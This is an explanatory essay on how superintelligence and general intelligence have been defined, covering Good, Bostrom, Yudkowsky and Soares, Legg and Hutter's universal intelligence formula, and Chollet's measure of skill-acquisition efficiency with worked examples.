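# What "much more intelligent than humans" means, and whether intelligence is one thing

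## What "much more intelligent than humans" is meant to say

Superintelligence is the usual name for a mind much more intelligent than humans. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, defines it in almost those words. Such a mind is hypothetical, and nearly everyone who writes about it is thinking of a machine. Much of the dispute about the idea is over what "intelligent" means. In everyday speech, the word covers book learning, quick wit, sound judgement and sometimes tact. AI researchers mostly use it to mean the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of situation, including by learning.

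Someone who calls a machine "much more intelligent than humans" usually means that it would be far better than people at solving problems in general, learning, and coping with unfamiliar situations. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, emphasizes problem-solving. It argues that just as people have built bulldozers stronger than themselves and aeroplanes that are faster, they can eventually build machines more capable at "general cognitive problem-solving". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives learning a larger place in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he says a machine matches humans in general intelligence if it has common sense and can learn, reason and plan well across a wide range of natural and abstract domains.

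Unfamiliar situations need a separate mention because a machine can do well in familiar ones by storing a great many answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They guessed that GPT-5, which OpenAI released that summer, was still less general at reasoning than a child, because it had plausibly memorised a vast number of shallow patterns where a child uses deeper mental machinery. Stronger models have since overtaken GPT-5, so that verdict is dated, but the distinction between memorised patterns and deeper reasoning still holds. It also applies to people. For example, a student who has learned last year's exam by heart looks very able until the questions change.

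### Definitions from 1965 to 2025

The idea is older than the current term. The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This standard is very demanding, since a machine that beat every physicist at physics but lost to the best historian at history would fail it. Good then argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". On its face, this argument only requires the machine to be far better than people at designing machines, so it would also apply to one that was mediocre at history.

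In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counts social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among them. A machine that calculates brilliantly but has no feel for people would therefore not qualify. The superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no individual can, because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

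In his 2014 book, Bostrom dropped the list and defined a superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes the "cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains of interest", which leaves open who decides which domains are of interest. Wilks (2019), an AI researcher critical of the book, quotes a preliminary definition that Bostrom concedes is vague, in which superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". This wording raises the comparison from "humans" to the best current human minds, but narrows the domains from "virtually all" to many very general ones. Wilks explains that the definition must specify general domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess, and a pocket calculator would otherwise count as a superintelligence.

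Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid the terms "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence", because each could reasonably mean several things. Someone who calls an AI generally intelligent might mean that it has whatever abilities gave rise to human civilisation, or only that people have begun to argue seriously about whether it is smarter than they are. They draw a comparison with chess, where nobody could name the day programs reached human level, but that day had clearly passed by the time programs could crush the world champion. They prefer two terms for AI that is clearly past human level. "Smarter-than-human" AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, though top humans may still win at a few tasks. "Superintelligent" AI is so far ahead that neither individuals nor real-world groups of people can compete with it in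 any practically important domain. They call these definitions very rough, and they use the two terms interchangeably for much of the book.

| Source | Term | People it has to beat | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | ultraintelligent machine | any individual, however clever | all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | superintelligence | the best human brains | practically every field |
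| Bostrom, 2014 | superintelligence | "humans", not further specified | virtually all domains of interest |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | smarter-than-human AI | the smartest individuals | a wide range of difficult tasks, with a few exceptions |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | superintelligent AI | individuals and groups | every practically important domain |

### The human reference point

None of these definitions uses the average person as its standard. The surveys Bostrom reports do. They asked experts when "human-level machine intelligence" would arrive, and defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A machine could meet that definition and still fall far short of Good's.

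People disagree about how long a way that is, and *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates this well with two invented scales of intelligence. The first, which the FAQ warns is not how IQ works, puts chimpanzees at 30, average humans at 100 and Einstein at 200. A machine gaining two points a year would need fifty years to get from the average person to Einstein. The second scale is based on how much evolutionary change separates them, and puts chimpanzees at 60, average humans at 98 and Einstein at 100. At the same rate, the machine would get from the average person to Einstein in one year. Whether one compares the machine with an average person or a genius therefore matters a great deal on the first scale but hardly at all on the second. The FAQ prefers the second because the step from chimpanzee to human took about five million years and minor changes in the brain, while the step from an average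 person to Einstein took only ordinary variation. This argument concerns how hard each step was to produce, and doesn't establish how much better each step makes a mind at solving problems.

Comparing a machine with humanity as a whole, rather than with individuals, makes more of a difference. People working together already outperform every individual at some things. The stock market, an example Yudkowsky and Soares use, predicts short-term prices across a huge range of goods and companies far better than any one person does. A machine could therefore outperform every individual scientist but not the scientific community, which divides its labour and preserves what earlier scientists learned. Bostrom's remark about companies and the scientific community is about which things count as a superintelligence, and it leaves open whether a superintelligence has to outperform them. Only under the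 last definition in the table does it have to.

### A shorthand for many claims

"Much more intelligent than humans" is shorthand for a long list of separate claims about performance, such as that the machine would design better experiments, write better software, plan better campaigns, and persuade more people. AISafety.info lists science, engineering, economic and military strategy, and persuasion, and adds that such a system would not be infinitely intelligent or able to solve every problem. Any one of these claims could be true while another was false, so each needs its own test. People use the short phrase because they expect the claims to come true more or less together, which is an empirical assumption that could be wrong.

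*Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, an essay on the risks of AI, treats an AI that "can far outdo humans in all areas" as a useful shortcut of this sort, but shows that it is too strict. A machine that far surpassed every human at everything except fine cooking would fail Good's definition, yet it could still cure cancer or conquer the earth. Outdoing people at everything would therefore be enough to make a machine that important, but it is not necessary. The essay instead proposes asking whether an AI can outwit people when its goals conflict with theirs. This test suits a reader who is worried about danger, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what intelligence is, because outwitting an opponent draws on many abilities at once.

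The comparison with bulldozers and aeroplanes obscures the fact that general problem-solving has no agreed unit. Strength and speed do have units, so two engineers with the right instruments will agree on which machine is stronger or faster. Because the shorthand "more intelligent" has the same grammatical form as "faster", it is easy to assume that it works the same way.

AI researchers use a few terms to spell out these claims. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it acts in and gets those observations from, such as a game, a laboratory or a market. A goal is an outcome that its actions aim to bring about. For the chess program Stockfish, the environment is the board and the opponent's moves, and the goal is checkmate. An environment is novel if neither the agent nor whoever built or trained it prepared for it specifically, as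 when somebody changes how the knight moves an hour before the match. An agent's generality is how wide a range of goals and environments it can handle or learn to handle. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter combined these terms when they described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A dimension of intelligence is an ability in which minds can differ separately from their other abilities. For example, two people with equally good memories may differ in how well they can picture a rotated shape.

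In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares use even fewer terms to describe what an agent does. They define intelligence by the work it does, as one might define an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but all of them turn other forms of energy into motion. On their account, intelligence does two kinds of work, predicting what one will observe and steering events towards an outcome.

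Prediction can be graded fairly objectively, though the grader has to choose the scoring rule with care. Suppose an event happens eight times in ten, and a forecaster's score is the probability he gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) A false claim of certainty scores 0.8 on average, so this rule rewards overconfidence. If the score is instead the logarithm of the probability, an honest forecast gives the best average score, and a forecaster who claims certainty receives an infinite penalty the first time he is wrong. The logarithm also gives the same total whether one treats the sky's colour and the wetness of the ground as one question or as two. Steering has no such neutral score, because one cannot grade it without knowing the destination, and two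 generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled while aiming at different outcomes.

"More intelligent" does not imply "morally better", because skill at reaching outcomes does not determine which outcomes an agent pursues. It does not imply consciousness either. Bostrom explicitly left open whether a superintelligence has experiences, and Muehlhauser (2012) declined to assume that intelligent machines would be conscious. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the word for capabilities, not for the processes that produce them. They point out that a machine doing world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would have enormous effects even if, by some definition, it were not truly intelligent.

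Social skill may not require feeling, either. *Superintelligence FAQ* argues that persuasion is a skill, and that some people have a lot of it while lacking normal emotions. It therefore sees no reason to expect AIs to resemble the nerdy humans people tend to picture, good with machines and bad with people. A machine might be better than everyone at winning friends and still feel nothing. Whether a superintelligence must be wise depends on the definition. Bostrom included "general wisdom" in his 1998 definition, so a superintelligence in that sense is wise by definition. Good did not mention wisdom, and neither do the 2014 and 2025 definitions, so anyone who uses one of those and expects a wise machine is adding an assumption.

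### Emotional, rational and instinctive

The common objection to this is that people seem to be clever in different ways. One woman argues superbly but cannot tell that her husband is upset. Her brother could not follow her argument, but he walks into a room and knows at once who has quarrelled with whom. A third person has good instincts and gets out of the way of trouble before he can explain why. On this view, intelligence can be emotional, rational or instinctive, and a person may have a lot of one kind and little of another, so it makes no sense to call one mind smarter than another without saying in which way. The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase.

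The threefold division goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, which divides the soul into reason, spirit (the part that feels anger and pride) and appetite (the part that feels hunger, thirst and lust). The match with rational, emotional and instinctive intelligence is loose, because Plato's parts are mainly sources of motive, not kinds of intelligence. Reason does the calculating, and the division explains how a thirsty man can want to drink and hold himself back at the same moment.

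The American neuroscientist Paul MacLean came closer in the twentieth century with his theory of the "triune brain", in which the human brain has three layers from successive stages of evolution: a reptilian one for instinct, an early mammalian one for emotion, and a "neomammalian" one for language, tool-making, abstract planning and self-awareness. According to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*, he thought of the layers as three semi-independent brains, each with "its own special intelligence" and its own memory. An article from McGill University partly blames the astronomer Carl Sagan for the idea's popularity, and describes the popular version as a crocodile, a panicky mouse and a pragmatic human fighting for control of one body.

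Neuroscientists now reject this picture. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, argue against both the idea that evolution added newer brain structures on top of older ones and the idea that the newer structures brought more complex psychological functions with them. They write that neurobiologists discredited this view long ago, although introductory psychology textbooks still widely repeat it. Anatomy alone is strong evidence against it, because MacLean's reptilian layer centres on the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that the earliest jawed fish already had, long before there were any reptiles.

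Psychology has no standard theory that divides intelligence into exactly three kinds, emotional, rational and instinctive. Psychologists and biologists study skill with emotions, rational judgement and instinct largely as separate subjects with separate methods, and not all of them count the three as kinds of intelligence.

This rules out the idea that everyone has three separate intelligences. The objection still holds, though, because it only requires comparing the woman, who argues well but misreads her husband, with her brother. It is also a bigger problem for some definitions than for others. Good's definition requires a machine to beat humans at everything, so he never had to say how to weigh better arguing against worse tact. Yudkowsky and Soares call a machine smarter than humans if it is better "overall", even if it loses at a few tasks, so their definition requires some way to combine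 performance across tasks.

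## Intelligence as success across many environments

Legg and Hutter's description of intelligence comes with a method for doing this, which they built by first collecting other people's definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. One psychologist calls intelligence the ability to solve new problems, another the capacity to profit by experience, and a third the skill of getting whatever one wants out of life.

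Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found three recurring features in the definitions of intelligence they collected. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

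That definition doesn't mention learning, although many of the collected definitions do. Legg and Hutter reply that the words "a wide range" already imply it. Nobody can prepare an agent for every environment it might meet, so an agent that does well in most of them must learn what each one requires. Legg and Hutter say a wide range also implies understanding and, in a longer paper, reasoning and planning. On their account, intelligence is the effect of such capacities, whichever ones the agent has. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether intelligence is one ability or many, because either could produce the same results.

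Some definitions in the collection don't fit. One psychologist defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, and another as the ability to think abstractly. The longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), builds its own definition from ten that share roughly the same perspective. It argues that most of the others are compatible with that perspective or merely replace "intelligence" with another undefined term.

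### The formula

Legg and Hutter then write their sentence as mathematics:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V(\pi, \mu)$$

The Greek letter upsilon on the left stands for the agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence. To calculate it, they multiply how well the agent does in each environment by a weight and add up the results.

The agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. The formula puts no conditions on how the agent works, so π could be a computer program or a person pressing keys.

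An environment, μ, is also a rule. Given the history so far, it fixes the probabilities of the agent's next observation and reward, where the reward is a number from 0 to 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and wins both coins if it is right. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the time, and an agent that always guesses two wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can change its guess. The sum runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, so it includes chess, mazes and many environments nobody has thought of.

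V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Adding up rewards raises the question of how patient an agent should be. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another earns 0.2 per step during 80 steps of exploring and 1.0 per step after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 steps but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. To avoid choosing a time horizon themselves, Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. How much early success counts then depends on how each environment spreads its rewards over time.

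K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because a program can do little better than spell it out. The weight 2^(-K) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

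Some weighting is unavoidable, because a finite total can't be split equally among infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. People who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. A more complicated rule, the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58. Testers count 10 as the intelligent answer, and a weighting that favours simple environments rewards agents, on average, for reasoning the same way. However, a complex environment can still be very easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

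Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score on this measure because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others, including trivial ones. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score by definition. At every step, it considers all the environments that fit what it has seen so far, weights them by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

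Legg and Hutter were unsure where a human would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for handling input from the human senses, so they wondered whether a person would score very high compared with some learning algorithms. A machine might therefore count as "much more intelligent than humans" on this measure because it excels in millions of tiny abstract worlds, and still be far worse than people at laboratory work or negotiation.

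### How the weights decide the winner

Suppose agent A, a specialist, scores 0.9 in the first of three environments and 0.2 in the other two, while agent B, an all-rounder, scores 0.6 in the first and 0.8 in the others. Which agent has the higher overall score depends on how much weight each environment gets.

| | Complexities of the three environments | Weights | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
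| First case | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.525 | 0.600 |
| Second case | 1, 4, 4 | 0.5, 0.0625, 0.0625 | 0.475 | 0.400 |

In the first case, A's total is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525. B's total is 0.600, so B is the more intelligent agent. In the second case, the programs that produce the last two environments are slightly longer, so those environments have less weight. A's total is then 0.475 and B's is 0.400, so A is the more intelligent agent. The agents and their scores in each environment are the same in both cases.

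A leads by 0.3 in the first environment and trails by 0.6 in each of the others, so it wins whenever the first environment weighs more than twice as much as the other two together. We can't say which agent is more intelligent until the complexities are fixed.

### The choice of programming language

An environment's complexity depends on the language its program is written in. A program that simulates a chessboard and an opponent takes many lines in an ordinary language, but only one word in a language with a built-in "chess" command. A score based on that second language would rank chess among the simplest environments, and Deep Blue would score much higher.

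Legg and Hutter were aware of this problem. They measure program length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program, and changing the reference machine amounts to changing the language. Any such machine can simulate any other using a translating program, so a change of machine adds at most the translator's length to an environment's complexity. A 20-bit translator adds little to the complexity of an environment that takes a million bits to describe, but the score uses complexity as an exponent, so 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. In the example above, changes of at most two bits in complexity reversed the ranking.

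They expected switching between simple reference machines to have only a minor effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without the restriction to simple machines, a suitable choice of machine brings AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also proved that any computable policy (any rule of behaviour a program could follow) can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if it repeats the same action for ever.

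A language could be designed to produce this result. Its shortest program by far would describe a world that rewards an agent for pressing the left-hand button every time, and gives no further reward once the agent has pressed anything else. That world would get nearly all the weight, so an agent that can only press left would score very highly, while an agent that experiments would score badly once it pressed another button. An AIXI designed around a different reference machine can fail such a test, but one designed around the new machine would get the highest score by definition.

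Nobody would choose such a language in good faith, but the theorem does mean that someone has to say which languages are sensible. It does not show that two sensible languages would rank a chess computer and a physicist differently. Legg and Hutter had mentioned attempts to identify the simplest reference machines, but conceded that these had not yet produced an elegant solution. Their formula therefore gives a family of scores, one for each reference machine. An agent that did at least as well as its rival in every environment, and better in some, would score higher on all of them. Ranking A and B, however, requires choosing a reference machine.

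Even a natural choice of language might give weights that are of little use on Earth. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) notes that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no agent can do better than it in one environment without doing worse in another. But agents that start with a lot of knowledge about Earth do better than AIXI there. Hibbard would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although AIXI would outperform Google's driving system in environments unrelated to driving.

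One response is to stop looking for a single correct weighting. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as an agent's expected performance relative to two distributions that the user supplies, one over environments and one over goals. The score is no longer universal, but anyone who disputes it can see which weights it depends on.

### A definition that nobody can compute

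No program can calculate K for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we would have to know what all the shorter ones do. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify them all, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. AIXI has the same problem, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) calls it more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

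Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare their definition with that of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical checks. If randomness were defined as passing those checks, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that still passed them all.

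This is a good reply at the level of the concept, but it leaves open how to compare a real machine with a real person. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by a computable substitute for K that also accounts for a program's running time. The closest existing test they could point to was José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which uses such a substitute to grade letter puzzles. The sequence a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x interleaves two simpler sequences, so it continues with g, and it has complexity 12. The C-Test gave sensible results with human subjects, but it only tests whether they can spot patterns. Legg and Hutter think it is essential that the subject's actions also change what happens next.

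### Whether speed and cost should count

The formula does not limit how much time or memory an agent uses. Agent and environment take turns, so an agent can think for a thousand years between moves without lowering its score. An agent that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table could also get the maximum score. Legg and Hutter say they do not care, as long as the agent succeeds in a huge range of environments.

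Other researchers make limited resources part of the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter call this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible machine has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to say so. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent just because they used so much of it. Legg and Hutter also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

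Goertzel disagrees, or at least wants a second measure. His "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" divides performance on each goal by the computational effort the agent used to reach it. The rat does beat the human on this measure if its brain gets the same results with less computation. A machine that outperformed every living scientist but needed a power station to do so might well score lower than they do.

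The two measures suit different purposes. People who worry about, or look forward to, machines much more intelligent than humans are mostly thinking about what such machines could do, so the electricity bill matters to them only if it is too high for anyone to afford. Someone judging how good a design is will care about the cost from the start. Speed is harder to leave out, because real environments keep changing while a machine computes. Even a perfect plan for stopping an epidemic is useless if it takes a century too long to produce.

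Legg and Hutter's score reflects one kind of efficiency, because an agent that needs fewer observations to learn which actions an environment rewards will usually collect more reward there. François Chollet, an AI researcher, later defined intelligence in similar terms, as efficiency at acquiring new skills.

### Where the goals come from

In this framework, the environment supplies rewards and the agent tries to collect as many as it can. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to treating goals as given from outside. A lawyer who leaves her firm to write novels, for example, has changed her mind about what to aim for, rather than become worse at maximising her salary. People seem to use their intelligence partly to work out what is worth aiming for.

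Legg and Hutter chose to give agents goals through rewards for practical reasons. An agent with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe it. An agent with a particular goal built in can pursue only that one. Telling an agent what to do requires it to understand language, which rules out even dogs and cats. People train dogs with treats instead, and a reward signal works in the same way. The dog's goal is always to get the treat, but the trainer can choose which trick earns it.

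They admit that this is a simplification, since the universe contains no rewards for particular agents, and the pain of touching a hot stove arises inside the person who touches it. But they could not let the agent set its own rewards, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that watches the environment and rewards the agent. This makes it clearer where rewards come from, but the agent still doesn't choose them, so the objection stands. The formula measures how well an agent pursues goals and doesn't measure its skill at choosing them.

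This also makes it harder to compare people with machines. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a puzzle game that a machine plays purely for points, while a person may give up some points to have more fun. If the person scores lower, the reason could be their preferences rather than their ability.

### Six definitions and Carnap's criteria

Arguments over definitions often depend on preference, because definitions are not true or false the way measurements are. Chen tries to avoid this by borrowing a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace vague everyday concepts with ones that scientists could use. Carnap asked whether the new concept is similar enough to the old one, exact, fruitful, and simple, with simplicity the least important. His example was "fish", which once covered whales. The zoologists' concept excludes them,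 and is a little less like the everyday one but far more useful.

Chen judges how fruitful a concept is by asking whether researchers can test for it with reasonable resources, and whether the results predict performance outside the test. He then examines six definitions of intelligence.

| Definition | In its favour, according to Chen | Main fault, according to Chen |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | easy to test, and useful in research on people | a machine can train for the test and fail elsewhere |
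| Solving complex problems | close to how AI researchers measure progress | nobody can say exactly what "complex" means |
| Maximising reward | simple, and useful in training machines | human and machine rewards are hard to compare |
| Adapting and achieving goals across environments | simple, with wide support among experts | too broad, and nobody can test every environment |
| Learning efficiently | discounts the advantage of having more data | implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up |
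| Predicting accurately | simple and easy to test | predicting something is not the same as acting on it |

The fourth definition covers Legg and Hutter as well as the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen cites a 2018 survey in which 56 per cent of respondents agreed with Wang's definition, more than agreed with any of the eight others. Wang's definition includes a limit on resources, which Legg and Hutter call superfluous or wrong.

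Grouping Legg and Hutter's formula with "adapting to the environment" is unfair to them. To show that this fourth definition is too broad, Chen points to viruses that infect several species and to tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing and extreme pressure. These are good counterexamples to "adapting to the environment" but not to the formula, because a tardigrade would get almost no reward in most of the environments it sums over, however well the animal's body copes with cold.

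Chen also complains that the definition neglects planning for the future, but V adds up rewards over the whole future. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with an agent at the foot of a playground slide. It can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a large one. Over two steps, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that looks only one step ahead keeps resting and gets a lower score. The complaint that nobody can test an agent in every environment is valid, and is a more practical form of the computability problem.

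Chen thinks prediction is the best of the six definitions, but incomplete. A weather-forecasting system predicts well, yet few people would call it intelligent, and a man who foresees rain but leaves his umbrella at home seems to lack something. Chen proposes a seventh definition, the "Extended Predictive Hypothesis", which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. He judges it the most satisfactory of the seven, though it is less simple. It resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's division of intelligence into prediction and steering.

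The verdict deserves some caution because Chen is evaluating his own proposal. He also concludes that the AI agents businesses now use are not intelligent, because they lack either the ability to make predictions unprompted or the capacity to benefit from them. This makes his concept a poor fit for people who call a machine more intelligent because it designs better experiments or writes better software, whether or not it benefits from doing so. His concept also leaves open how much weight to give each environment. One forecaster may benefit from his predictions at sea and another on the stock exchange, and somebody still has to decide how much each environment counts to say who benefits more overall.

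## Intelligence as learning to handle what is new

A score for results leaves out most of how an agent came to achieve them, however the environments are weighted. Two students may get the same mark in Spanish although one has had three weeks of lessons and the other grew up in Madrid. Their marks don't show that they are equally good at learning languages. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and treats the skills themselves as the product of intelligence.

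### Buying skill

Chollet argues that a developer with enough resources can give a machine any level of skill at a known task. The developer can build in the knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or give the machine more practice. OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for people who were not champions to find reliable ways to beat it.

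The extreme case is a program that stores situations with the right response to each. In a new situation, it gives the response stored for the most similar one. With enough examples, this program could master any video game, but its ability to handle anything new is tiny and does not grow with the data.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a grandmaster must have learned it using abilities that would also have served for many other things. Developers can build a machine that plays chess without giving it those abilities. Chollet thinks this explains why people stop calling a feat intelligent once a machine can do it, which looks like changing the standard. On his view, the intelligence was in the engineers, and their chess program has no more of it than the paper a proof is written on.

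Skill still matters, but developers can only build it into a machine for tasks they have thought of. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to ask how well a machine learns.

### The parts of the definition

Chollet's definition relates skill to four other things, including scope, the set of tasks on which we compare systems. He thinks the value of a scope is subjective and recommends tasks that matter to people. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every possible mind on one absolute scale.

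Priors are the part of a task's solution that the system contains before it starts. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so storing an encyclopaedia of botany would not lower a program's score at chess. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while practising. If a course has a hundred lessons, Chollet counts only ten for a fast learner that gets everything it needs from the first ten, and all hundred for a slow learner that needs them all.

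Generalisation difficulty is how far the behaviour that a task finally requires differs from the simplest behaviour that worked during practice. Suppose a program is given two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The very short rule "true if greater than zero" fits both. If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", that rule fails, but a longer program that stores both points and gives the label of the nearer one gets it right. In a task with no generalisation difficulty, the simplest rule that fits the practice points also works on the new ones.

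In simplified form, Chollet's formula is:

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\left[\text{value} \times \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

Invented numbers for a single task with a value of 1 show how it works. All three programs below end up equally skilled.

| | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
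|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.225 |
| Program with the answers built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The slow learner gets half the fast learner's score because it needed more information to reach the same skill. The third program needed very little practice but scores lowest, because its built-in knowledge increases the denominator and reduces the difficulty left to overcome.

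The full formula defines priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of the shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter defined complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. The formula also doesn't solve the weighting problem.

For Chollet, the more intelligent of two systems with the same scope and similar priors is the one that reaches a fixed level of skill with less experience. He does not treat the highest skill each eventually attains as a measure of intelligence. A machine that became the world's best physicist after a million times a physicist's experience would have the superhuman performance that Bostrom's definition asks for in that field, but by Chollet's definition it would be less intelligent than the physicist. Chollet sees no reason why human efficiency should be the upper limit, so a machine could be superhuman in his sense too if it learned more efficiently than humans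 do.

Chen's complaint that such definitions make people less intelligent as they grow up is partly justified here, because an adult brings more knowledge to a task than a child and so gets less credit for reaching the same level of skill. Chollet partly avoids this problem. He regards strategies for learning as intelligence itself, so he doesn't count them among the priors that a test should control for. An adult who has learned how to learn therefore gets credit for it, even if the facts she picked up on the way count against her.

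### Grades of novelty

A system can show that it learns efficiently only when it meets something new, and a situation can be new to the system but familiar to its developers. If an engineer programs a chess system with the reply to a rare opening, the system will handle that opening the first time it meets it, but only because the engineer supplied the reply. Chollet calls success in situations new to the system "system-centric generalisation", and success in situations new to both the system and its developers "developer-aware generalisation". For humans, evolution takes the developer's place, and people meet this stricter standard whenever they cope with something that none of their ancestors faced.

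Situations also vary in how new they are to the system handling them. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility has nothing new to handle. One that tells cats from dogs in new photographs handles new examples of a familiar task, which Chollet calls local generalisation. A household robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show broad generalisation within one area of life. Extreme generalisation means handling tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet knew of it only in living things.

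*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares two people who have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises her routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, turn by turn, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her routes, but Beth is better at driving everywhere else and can also work out how to avoid the rush hour. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we should judge how general a mind is by how much it learns, rather than how much it knows. They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality.

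Alice would do better than Beth on a driving test along the route to the hardware store. Only a destination that neither woman expected would reveal the difference between them, and even then Beth might just know this town better. Her map will be useless after she next moves, but her habit of looking for the layout behind the routes will still be useful. To find out whether she is the better learner, we would have to test both women in a second town.

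### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet published a test along with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, 3.3 pairs on average. In one puzzle, a red shape slides towards a blue shape until they touch. In another, the missing part of a symmetrical pattern appears. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new "before" grid, drawing the "after" grid from scratch with the correct size and every square right.

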